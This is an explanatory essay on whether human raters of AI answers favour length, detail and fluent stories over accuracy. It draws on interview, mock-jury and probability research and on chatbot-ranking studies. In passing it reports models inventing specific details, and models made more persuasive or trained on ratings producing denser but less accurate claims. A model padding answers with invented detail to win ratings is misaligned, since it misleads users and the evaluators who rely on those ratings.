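Interviewers often ask candidates to describe something they have done, such as handling an angry client. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, note that researchers have compared the replies to storytelling. Some people can make an ordinary experience sound spectacular. Huffcutt and Murphy imagine a technically excellent but a little distant tax accountant who loses the job to a livelier, less capable rival. Speaking well is a qualification for a sales job, but in accountancy it mostly adds error to the interview score.

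Psychologists have mainly studied this through impression management, a candidate's attempts to control how others see them. Levashina and colleagues combined 13 studies of interviews with some structure and found a correlation of 0.26 between self-promotion and interview ratings. In an earlier meta-analysis they report, the correlation for verbal tactics in general was 0.27 in loosely structured interviews and 0.17 in highly structured ones, so structure seems to reduce the effect without removing it.

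These correlations don't show how much of the higher score is undeserved. A candidate who has led three successful projects has more to boast about than one who has led none, so self-promotion and ability may be correlated. Levashina and colleagues similarly distinguish honest self-promotion from inventing achievements.

The evidence is mixed on whether making things up helps candidates. In one study, candidates who made up experiences did better, but in another they got lower ratings in mock interviews. In one experiment, students asked to behave like real applicants scored higher than students asked to be honest, but in another, instructions to fake made no significant difference.

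A well-told example therefore probably gets a higher rating than it should, but these studies don't show how much higher. To find out, researchers would have to keep the facts of a story the same and change only how it is told, which is much harder with job candidates than with written answers.

### When a thousand ratings are worth 290

In surveys, an interviewer's tone or choice of follow-up question can influence what people say, so respondents who share an interviewer tend to give slightly more similar answers. Ratings of model answers become correlated in the same way when a strict rater marks down a whole batch. Treating those ratings as independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

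The design effect measures the loss. If each rater judges m answers and any two ratings by the same rater correlate at ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent ratings by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 20 raters each rate 50 answers and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 1,000 ratings then carry as much information as 1,000 / 3.45, or about 290, independent ones. The true margin of error is √3.45, or about 1.86, times the one calculated by assuming that all 1,000 ratings are independent.

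| Raters | Answers per rater | Total ratings | Design effect (ρ = 0.05) | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 690 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 25.95 | 385 |

Recruiting more raters helps far more than giving the same raters more work. With 20 raters and a ρ of 0.05, the ratings can provide at most as much information as 20 / 0.05 = 400 independent ratings, however many each rater completes.

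The formula applies when each rater gets a random batch of answers and the researcher wants an average score. It overstates the uncertainty in a comparison of two models if every rater judges both, because a rater's strictness lowers both models' scores and cancels out. Choices by the same rater can still be correlated, though, because tastes don't cancel in the same way. Someone who likes long answers, for example, will favour the wordier model in every pair.

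The design effect also doesn't account for bias that all raters share. Such a bias doesn't make ratings within one rater's batch more alike than ratings from different batches, so the average would be wrong even if ρ were zero.

### Reading, checking and comparing

The 0.42 validity of structured interviews doesn't predict how valid ratings of models will be, because interviewers have to predict months or years of work, which also depend on the candidate's health, colleagues and luck. A rater who judges whether an answer is correct can in principle do much better, because the answer is already right or wrong.

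Raters can also reread a doubtful sentence and look up a date, whereas an interviewer usually has to take a candidate's account of an old project on trust. But Wu and Aji's judges generally didn't check thoroughly, and a rater who looks nothing up is in much the same position as the students who watched the recorded interviews.

Written answers leave out smiles, eye contact and tone of voice. In the earlier meta-analysis that Levashina and colleagues cite, such nonverbal tactics were more strongly linked to ratings than verbal ones, at 0.40 in loosely structured interviews and 0.30 in highly structured ones. This part of the interviewer's problem should largely disappear for text, but polished wording can still affect ratings. If two models are both consistently fluent, fluency can't distort their ranking much, but it can still lead raters to accept errors from both.

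People who chat with a model before rating it lose some of the advantages of rating a fixed text because, like unstructured interviewers, they choose their own follow-up questions. Dana and colleagues warn that people tend to look for answers that confirm the impression they already have. Levashina and colleagues describe a study in which follow-up questions increased faking, and candidates said they had taken the questions as hints about which answers mattered. Similarly, a chatbot may make up a supporting example when a user presses it for one.

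A rater can also compare many answers to the same prompt. An interviewer can't really do this, because a candidate remembers their first answer. If a model gives three different dates for the same battle in three attempts, the rater can tell that at least two are wrong without knowing any history, even though any one of them might have seemed convincing on its own. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake each time, and the rater may then trust the wrong date more than if they had seen it only once.

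## Why do specific details and stories make a claim more believable?

In mock trials, unlike in job interviews, researchers write the accounts themselves, so they can add a detail or rearrange the evidence and see whether verdicts change. Like raters of model answers, mock jurors judge accounts of things they didn't see and can't easily check.

### Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi

Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, gave people written court cases with conflicting eyewitnesses. In one, about a car that had hit a pedestrian, the relative amount of detail on each side affected how credible the witnesses seemed and how readers divided the blame. In the other, about a robbery and murder, the amount of detail from the prosecution's eyewitness affected judgements of guilt. Some readers explained that a witness who gave more detail must have a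 better memory, both for trivial matters and for the culprit.

In 1989, the same two psychologists tested details that had no bearing on who committed the crime, in a study Bell describes in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* College students read about a trial in which the prosecution's eyewitness identified the defendant and the defence's eyewitness said the culprit was someone else. The defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" in one version and "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi" in another. The prosecution witness mentioned only a few store items, and in some versions she also admitted that she couldn't remember what they were.

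When she admitted this, 47% of the students voted guilty after the vague defence testimony and 6% after the detailed version. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail made no significant difference. Bell concludes that the students were drawing inferences about memory, so once they knew that one witness remembered the sweets and the other didn't, they also trusted the first witness's memory for the face.

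That inference may be wrong. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified a culprit correctly had less accurate memories of peripheral details than other witnesses. Perhaps a person who looks closely at a face has less attention left for other details.

The effect of trivial detail is also unreliable. Bell reports that he and a colleague later ran four studies of whether minor details make a speaker seem more honest, and none found a significant effect. These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, which were about memory, since a forgetful witness can still be honest. But they suggest that the gap between 6% and 47% is unusually large. In *Effects of detail in eyewitness testimony on decisions by mock jurors* (Heath, Grannemann and colleagues, 1997), 283 people read a similar case, and detail improved their assessments of a witness when the opposing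 witness gave none.

In both the 1989 and the 1997 experiments, detail helped when there was a vaguer account to compare it with. In pairwise preference rating, the rater likewise sees an answer with names and dates next to one without them. If the effect depends on this contrast, detail should influence choices between two answers more than it influences scores for answers shown alone.

### Adding details makes a claim less likely to be wholly true

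Suppose that an answer says a bridge collapsed because of a design fault, and that this has a probability of 0.8. The answer then adds the year, the engineer's name, the number of deaths and the outcome of an inquiry. Each of these details has a probability of 0.9, given that everything before it is true. The probability that the whole answer is true is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.52

With ten such details it would be 0.28. The details don't make the design fault any less likely, but each one adds another chance of an error in the answer.

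By the conjunction rule, the probability that two things are both true can't be higher than the probability of either one alone. People often break this rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who was outspoken and very bright, and who had been deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the longer description. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy.

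Knowledge of the subject didn't prevent this error. In another experiment, 103 physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual with that condition, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of rankings put the combination above the unusual symptom alone. The researchers asked 62 of the physicians whether they had assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only symptom, and 60 said they had not.

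Details that supply a cause or a motive are especially persuasive. Some students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman convicted of smuggling by how likely they were. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as likelier than his being a drug addict. When the finding also said that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. But the version with the motive must be less probable, because he could have killed the employee for many other reasons.

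In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a conference on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. A rater who reads a detailed answer without seeing a plainer one is in the same position.

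One objection is that participants might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or have chosen the more informative description, as people do in conversation. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to rule this out. When they changed the shorter option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% of 75 students still rated the longer one as more probable. When they asked 60 students which option they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the longer one. Both figures are well below the original 85%, so the wording probably explains part of that result. Later critics have argued that people sensibly infer from the context that "probable" doesn't mean mathematical probability.

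The wording matters even more in other problems. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher figure for the second question, which is impossible. The share fell to 25% when the researchers instead asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% when students also had to estimate beforehand how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the rates don't show how often people make this mistake in ordinary life.

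### The same evidence as a story

Changing the order of the evidence can influence a verdict even without any extra detail. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, played 130 college students a recording of 100 sentences that summarised a real murder trial. Half the sentences supported the prosecution and half supported the defence, which argued that the accused had acted in self-defence. Each side's evidence came either in story order, following the events as they had happened, or in witness order, following the testimony at the original trial. The percentages of students who voted guilty were:

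| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Story order gained the prosecution about 22 percentage points and the defence about 26, averaged across the other side's order. The students heard the same sentences in every condition, so the differences can't come from the content of the evidence. Better memory doesn't seem to explain them either. In a later experiment, Pennington and Hastie again found that verdicts depended on how easily people could construct a story, although people remembered the evidence equally well in all conditions.

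Pennington and Hastie explain these results with the story model, in which jurors turn the evidence into a story of what happened, fill the gaps with guesses about motives and causes, and choose the verdict that best fits the story. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, an essay on the 1995 murder trial, Hastie and Pennington (1996) write that a juror's acceptance of a story depends on its coverage, meaning how much of the evidence it accounts for, and its coherence. A coherent story does not contradict itself or the accepted evidence, fits what the juror knows about the world, and has no important parts missing. Jurors are also more confident in a story if it is the only coherent one.

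The students' confidence didn't fit this last idea well. Those who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the other students, whichever verdict they chose. They should have been less sure, because they had two easily constructed stories to choose from. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this result. Perhaps an orderly presentation makes people feel they have understood a case, and that feeling raises their confidence even when the opposing case is just as orderly.

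A rater can judge most of these qualities from the answer alone. An answer about the causes of a war may seem consistent, complete and plausible to someone who knows little history. Coverage is harder to judge this way. Jurors hear evidence separately from each lawyer's story, so they can check what a story leaves out. A rater often has no evidence beyond what the answer includes, and an answer will usually account for the facts it contains.

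Hastie and Pennington write in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* that a consistent and plausible story also leads jurors to give too little weight to the credibility of its sources. The four trial judges they observed working through the same kind of case constructed stories too, but spent much more time than jurors on credibility and on how strongly each inference followed. Four judges are far too few to establish a difference. Hastie and Pennington acknowledge other limits: the research deals mainly with criminal trials, it leaves out cases that provoke strong emotion or prejudice, and a few mock jurors didn't seem to go through every step that the model describes.

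### Four explanations

Bell and Loftus's readers treated detail as a sign of a good memory. A rater could similarly treat it as a sign of expertise, assuming that someone who knows the exact year and the engineer's name probably knows why the bridge fell. If so, even irrelevant detail, like the Diet Pepsi, should make a claim more believable.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by how well a description matches what they expect. If so, only details that fit should make a claim more believable. Feminism made the description of Linda more convincing because it suited her. When they combined two clashing qualities, in a man who is bored by music and plays jazz as a hobby, people correctly judged the combination less probable than either quality alone. Heath and colleagues varied whether the details were typical of the situation, and both typical and atypical details improved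 assessments of the witness. This result is easier to explain if readers were judging the witness's memory. The two explanations may well apply to different tasks, since Linda's description had no witness whose memory people could judge.

Ease of reading can also make a statement seem true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in easily readable colours, such as blue and red, and others were in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow. The students judged the easily readable statements true more often than the others, which they judged true at chance level. Colour has no bearing on whether these statements are true, so the study clearly demonstrates an irrelevant influence, but the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. In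 a meta-analysis of 70 studies, repeating a statement had a larger effect, at 0.49.

Ease of reading could explain why story order helps, since a chronological account is simpler to follow. It doesn't explain the effect of added details well, because they usually make a text longer and harder to take in. It may also matter less when everything is easy to read. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discreptant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, describe the hypothesis that a statement gains credibility when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several that were hard. If that hypothesis is right, an easy-to-read answer would gain little when the others are equally easy to read.

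The last explanation is that people respond to the mere presence of a reason. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people about to use a photocopier. When the person had only a few pages to copy, an empty reason (that they had to make copies) worked about as often as a real one. When they had more pages, the empty reason didn't help. The experiment measured willingness to do a favour, so it's only indirect evidence about belief. But it suggests that a reader with little at stake may accept a sentence that starts with "because" without considering whether it explains anything.

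These explanations suggest different remedies. If raters treat detail as a sign of expertise, it may help to tell them that a model can produce detail without expertise. If they respond to ease of reading, this warning would probably help less, because that response doesn't require them to reason that easy text is true.

### When detail really is evidence

Trusting a detailed account can be reasonable. A reader may want to know how likely the main claim is to be true, given that the speaker was able to supply details, and details can properly raise that probability. The conjunction rule concerns a different probability, that the claim and its details are all true.

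Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that speakers give detail in 60% of true accounts and 20% of false ones. The probability that a detailed account is true is then

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

An account without detail has a probability of being true of only (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33, so the reader is right to be more suspicious of it.

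Both calculations can apply to the same account. Suppose four added details raise the probability of the main claim to 0.75, and each detail is 0.9 likely given the rest. The probability that the whole account is true is then 0.75 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.49. The reader should trust the main claim more because of the details, but should still expect about even odds of an error somewhere in the account.

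Research on memory and lying gives some support to the first assumption, that true accounts contain more detail. Work on reality monitoring, which is how people tell memories of real events from imagined ones, suggests that memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds, places and times. Some psychologists therefore look for such details in statements from suspects and witnesses. In the verifiability approach, investigators count only details they could check, such as a named companion or a card payment. The reasoning is that liars want to seem forthcoming but fear being caught, so they prefer details that nobody can check.

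True and false accounts differ in these ways on average, but they overlap considerably. Suppose that half the accounts are true, that true accounts contain half a standard deviation more checkable detail than false ones, and that the amount of detail follows a normal distribution with the same spread in each group. Even the best possible cut-off would then classify only about 60% of accounts correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The example with 60% and 20% assumes quite a strong cue, because a reader who believed every detailed account and no others would be right 70% of the time.

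Detail can also hurt a speaker when someone is checking the account. In the Simpson trial, the prosecution committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation. According to Hastie and Pennington's essay, this helped the defence, which found many small inconsistencies in the technicians' descriptions of their work. A vaguer account would have given the defence less to attack. The essay is an interpretation written after the verdict, but it illustrates why an honest and well-informed speaker can usually give more detail safely than a liar can.

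### A speaker who always has details

Now suppose that a speaker supplies detail in 60% of true accounts and also in 60% of false ones. The probability that a detailed account is true is (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.5, exactly what it was before the speaker said anything. It makes no difference whether the shared rate is 60% or 95%. Detail is evidence only to the extent that the two rates differ:

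| Detail in true accounts | Detail in false accounts | Probability that a detailed account is true |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.51 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.50 |

A rater may have learned from experience with people that detailed accounts are true 75% of the time. Relying on detail is reasonable with those people, but a rater who expects the same rate from a speaker in the last row will be overconfident by 25 percentage points.

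A fluent language model is probably closer to the last row than a human witness is. A person who invents a detail has to think of it, remember it and risk someone checking it. A model produces a made-up name in the same way as a real one, with no extra effort, and doesn't have to face the person it misled. Wu and Aji's experiment shows that a model can invent such details, since one of GPT-4's flawed answers named the made-up John Zen. But the researchers had asked for errors, so the answers don't show how often a model adds such details when asked for a correct answer.

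Models may also differ from the last row in ways that make detail useful as evidence of accuracy. A model that admits uncertainty, or gives only a general answer when it has little information on a subject, will supply less detail when it's likely to be wrong. Detail could also help indicate which model wrote an answer. If stronger models give more detail, detailed answers will be more accurate on average in a collection from many models, even if detail doesn't help identify which of a single model's answers are right.

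Researchers could estimate the two rates directly by giving a model questions with known answers, letting it answer at any length, and counting the specific claims in its correct and incorrect replies. They would need to compare questions of similar difficulty, because models give more detail and make fewer mistakes about a famous battle than an obscure one. Whether raters are misled is a separate question that has to be tested with experiments on detailed wrong answers and longer explanations.

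People who use a model often and find out when it was wrong might learn to correct this habit. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on computer interfaces in which appearance strongly influenced people at first and in one-off tests, but mattered much less over time. Most raters' work resembles a one-off test, because they score an answer, move on to the next and never learn whether a detail like the engineer's name was real.

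Checkable details, until someone checks them, are also weaker evidence from a model than from a person. A human witness who names a companion gives some evidence of honesty before anyone calls the companion, because a liar would fear the call. A model has no such fear, so a precise reference in its answer gives a rater little reason to believe it until someone looks it up. Looking it up is very useful, since a nonexistent book or a wrong page number is much easier to expose than a vague generalisation.

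## Do raters prefer long, detailed answers to accurate ones?

To test whether people put detail before accuracy, researchers need answers that have one without the other. Wu and Aji's experiment used twelve versions of each answer, including a short correct one and a longer one with several major errors.

### Long and wrong against short and right

Anyone could follow the 40 questions, which involved no mathematics, coding or creative writing. Each version was compared with every other version twice on every question, once on the left of the screen and once on the right, for a total of 5,280 comparisons (66 pairs × 2 positions × 40 questions). The 377 crowdworkers made about 14 judgments each, or roughly one per comparison. The 20 experts judged only 200 of the comparisons.

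These are the resulting Elo ratings, which are the same in the 2023 preprint and in the version that Wu and Aji published in 2025:

| Kind of answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
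| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Both groups ranked the long correct answer first, but the crowd also ranked every kind of long answer above every kind of short one. The crowd's ratings were 1025 for a long answer with several major errors and 970 for a short correct one, which gives the long answer an expected score of 0.58 in a direct comparison. The experts' ratings were 892 for the long answer and 1029 for the short one, which gives the long answer an expected score of 0.31.

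The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga. It's hard to believe the detail made this convincing. Many crowdworkers may have skimmed the answers, and a rater can see which answer is longer without reading either. The narrow spread of the crowd's ratings fits this explanation, because careless clicking pulls every rating towards the starting value of 1000.

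A less worrying explanation is that the raters followed their instructions. Wu and Aji point out that the requested criteria included the level of detail, so some preference for longer answers was to be expected. But the instructions can't fully explain the preference, because when crowdworkers judged accuracy on its own, they still rated long answers with major errors (1030) above short correct ones (963). Experts rated the short correct answers higher (1040, against 963 for the long answers with major errors). A halo effect could explain the crowdworkers' ratings, but so could skimming.

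Oddly, the crowd rated short answers with one minor error (1002) above those with none (970). This could easily be noise, but the errors may also have made the short answers look more specific, since they were mostly invented names and wrong numbers.

The experts' ratings are rough. Their 200 comparisons come to about three for each of the 66 pairings, so the ratings depend heavily on how each kind of answer did against other kinds. The figures on length also conflict. The longer answer won 57.1% of the crowd's verdicts and 51.9% of the experts', and Wu and Aji conclude that the experts were the least biased towards length. Yet in the table, the short version of an answer has a rating that averages 154 points below the long version's with the experts and only 93 points below with the crowd. The percentages include many pairs of nearly equal length, which pulls them towards 50%, but that doesn't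 fully explain the experts' figure. With so few comparisons, it isn't safe to say that expertise reduces the preference for length. There is better evidence that experts penalise factual errors more heavily, since their ratings fall with each step from correct to major errors, for both short and long answers.

The same conflict can arise without planted errors. Kabir and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, had programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. The participants sometimes preferred ChatGPT's answers for their thoroughness and polished language, although many contained mistakes, which the participants often missed. Comparing programming answers is closer to real work than a question about stress. But the two sources differed in tone, length and accuracy, so we can't tell from this comparison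 how much length mattered.

### What wins a vote on Chatbot Arena

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, tried to identify which properties of an answer explain people's votes. They took about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties and longer conversations, and described each answer by 29 properties, such as its length, friendliness, formatting and number of errors. They measured length by counting words and used GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, to assess nearly all the other properties. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote a reference answer to help it spot errors.

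For each pair, a property scores +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. (For errors, fewer counts as more.) The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

P(A wins) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Here φ is the score on a property, α is the weight that voters appear to give it, and σ is the function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers differ only in one property, σ(α) is the chance that the answer with more of that property wins.

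Voters favoured answers with fewer severe errors but were practically indifferent to lesser errors. Averaged over different types of request, and with everything else equal, an answer with fewer severe errors would win 62.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for fewer moderate errors and 49.0% for fewer minor errors. Length was among the three most favoured properties for requests for advice, for casual conversation and for knowledge questions. For advice, the other two were rich information and good formatting, but for knowledge questions the absence of severe errors came first and length second.

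Voters also disliked answers that admitted the model's limits. Length puts an honest model at a further disadvantage, because a guess can be much longer than "I don't know."

GPT-4-Turbo's own choices were much more sensitive to severe errors, at 76.2%, and Li and colleagues conclude that humans care less about correctness. The comparison is unfair to the humans because GPT-4-Turbo also labelled the errors. If it wrongly marked a true statement as false, it would probably repeat the mistake when choosing between the answers, while a better-informed voter would seem to be ignoring an error. Mistaken labels also make voters look less sensitive to errors than they are. Four of the researchers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 85.1% of the detected errors.

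The researchers then tested whether these preferences could be exploited. They told four models to write answers with the three properties that humans liked most for that type of request, and two of the researchers judged the results on 80 requests. The models' win rates against a fixed set of GPT-4-Turbo answers rose by at most 3.75 percentage points, or three answers out of 80, and two of the four models didn't gain at all. Telling the models to use the three least-liked properties lowered their win rates by 2.5 to 20 points. The judges knew what the study was about and may have read more carefully than an ordinary visitor, but the result is a reason to doubt that deliberately adding a property that predicts votes will win more of them.

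### Taking length out of the ranking

By 2024 some Chatbot Arena rankings looked wrong to people who used the models. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was better. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, proposed that length and formatting partly explained these rankings and introduced a correction called style control.

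Style control starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which β_A and β_B are the two models' scores, and adds a term for each countable feature of the two answers:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four features are length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the numbers of lists, headers and passages in bold. Each z is based on the relative difference between the answers:

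z = normalised value of (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference in length relative to the total length of the two answers. A 20-token difference counts as about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1020), but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60). The regression estimates all the β and γ values together, and the β values become the new scores.

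| What the regression controls for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as it usually is after normalising, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong model's would win σ(0.249), or 56%, of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is in the regression, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Without the length term, the coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length or of something correlated with it.

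Some models moved a long way in the ranking, in which several models can share a place:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

All of these models are now obsolete, but the pattern is still informative. The leading model kept its place, and two small models with long or heavily formatted answers fell the most. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when they controlled for formatting alone. A feature with a small coefficient can therefore have a large effect on the rank of a model that is unusual in that feature.

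Automated judges seem to have favored longer answers even more than people did. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 chose the longer answer 67.9% of the time, compared with the crowd's 57.1%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a similar correction for a ranking judged by a language model. The correction estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long, and it raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

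### When the correction takes away earned credit

Style control estimates the effect of length largely from differences between prompts, rather than simply penalising models that write a lot. This is because each model has its own β, which already accounts for how good it is on average. If model A beats model B more often on the prompts where A's answer is relatively long, the coefficient for length goes up.

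An answer may be longer on a particular prompt because it contains more of what the user needed. LMSYS give the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The regression has no measure of quality apart from the votes, so it attributes the benefit of those steps to length.

Suppose that one extra unit of length usually adds useful content worth 0.20 in the formula, and that voters' preference for length itself adds 0.05. The estimated coefficient will be 0.25. The correction then takes about 43 Elo points from a model whose answers are typically one unit longer than its rivals', although about 35 of those points came from useful content. If the extra length had added nothing useful and the bias had been the full 0.25, the votes would look the same, but removing all 43 points would be correct.

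The correction can also be too small. If models ramble on questions they can't answer, their long answers will tend to be worse, and the coefficient will understate how much voters like length.

A style-controlled score still reflects everything that influenced the votes apart from the four controlled features. That may include charm, flattery or a confident tone as well as correctness, so the score does not measure accuracy. LMSYS acknowledge that their analysis is observational and wrote that they looked forward to randomised trials of length and formatting. A trial could show voters longer and shorter versions of an answer that make the same claims, so that any difference in votes would be due to length.

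The website, now called Arena, has kept the method. Its release of past rankings includes versions with and without style control for text, images, search and documents. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025, because style had different effects in search than in chat. Voters' preference for length evidently depends on what they are asking for, which is another reason not to treat 0.249 as a fixed measure of that preference.

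Others have added more terms to the same kind of regression. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds emojis and the emotional tone of an answer. In May 2026, Arena began to correct for two influences on votes that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. These are a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes controls for length, formatting and loading time in a rival ranking. Each added term corrects for an influence that someone has thought of and can count. A control for length treats an invented reference the same as a real one, because both just add a few tokens.

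### More facts, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion rather than ratings in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had people discuss political issues with language models, recorded how much participants' opinions changed, and checked the models' factual claims. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

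People may be responding to the quantity of facts rather than their quality. This is plausible because someone discussing taxes or immigration is unlikely to stop and look up each figure. A model told to supply as many facts as possible may also run out of well-established ones and move on to doubtful ones.

But these results don't show that the false claims persuaded people. If a model makes 20 claims and 15 are true, those 15 may account for all of the persuasion. The experiments do show that density can rise as accuracy falls, and that persuasion may then rise with density. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a change of opinion as a sign that an answer was good. However, participants didn't choose between an accurate case and a dense one, and the experiments don't show what they would have preferred had they known about the errors.

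### Is length a fair signal?

A rater who can't check an answer might reasonably guess that the longer one is better. Whether this is a bias or a sensible rule depends on how often the longer answer is more accurate.

Some evidence suggests that cutting answers short does harm. Researchers at the company Giskard used a set of tests called Phare to measure how well models resist making things up. The Decoder reports that instructions such as "Answer briefly" reduced some models' resistance by as much as 20%. The researchers say this is because correcting a false assumption often takes more words than going along with it. If someone asks why a battle took place in a year when it didn't, a short answer can supply a reason, but a good answer has to explain that the date is wrong.

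Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini did much worse when they had to be brief, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed about the same. These results date from spring 2025 and newer models have replaced all six, so the figures are out of date. The mechanism could still apply to questions that contain a false assumption. On other questions, brevity might help, for instance when a model would otherwise follow a correct answer with claims it can't support.

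Even where the effect is large, it doesn't justify a rater's preference for length. Giskard's researchers compared one model's answers with and without an instruction to be short, while a rater usually compares answers from two models, neither of which was told how long to be. One answer may be longer because it corrects the user's mistake, or because the developer trained the model to write a lot. Training on human ratings can also make answers longer, and then length becomes a worse sign of accuracy as more raters rely on it. In Wu and Aji's experiment, length was no sign of accuracy, since the long and short answers had the same range of errors. Raters who relied on it there were using a rule that may have worked for them elsewhere.

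A longer answer can be more likely to get its main point right and also more likely to contain an error somewhere. It may therefore be better for a user who only wants to know whether two medicines are safe together, but worse for an editor who will print every sentence. A rating of "better" doesn't show which of these needs the answer meets.

A rule of thumb that is right 60% of the time helps a single reader who can't check anything. It doesn't become more accurate when a hundred raters follow it, because they all make the same mistakes.

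### Liking detail and preferring it to accuracy

There is good evidence that raters like long answers, both from a controlled experiment with crowdworkers and from thousands of real votes. The voters wrote their own questions and weren't paid, so they had no financial reason to rush. But raters can like detail and still care more about accuracy. To show that they prefer detail to accuracy, a study has to make them choose between the two, and few studies have varied both.

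| Study | Length or detail | Accuracy | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | Researchers varied length | Researchers varied it | Chose between answers |
| Kabir and colleagues | Differed between the two sources | Researchers assessed it | Chose between answers |
| Li and colleagues | Researchers counted words | GPT-4-Turbo labelled errors | Voted on a website |
| LMSYS | Researchers counted tokens and formatting | Not measured | Voted on a website |
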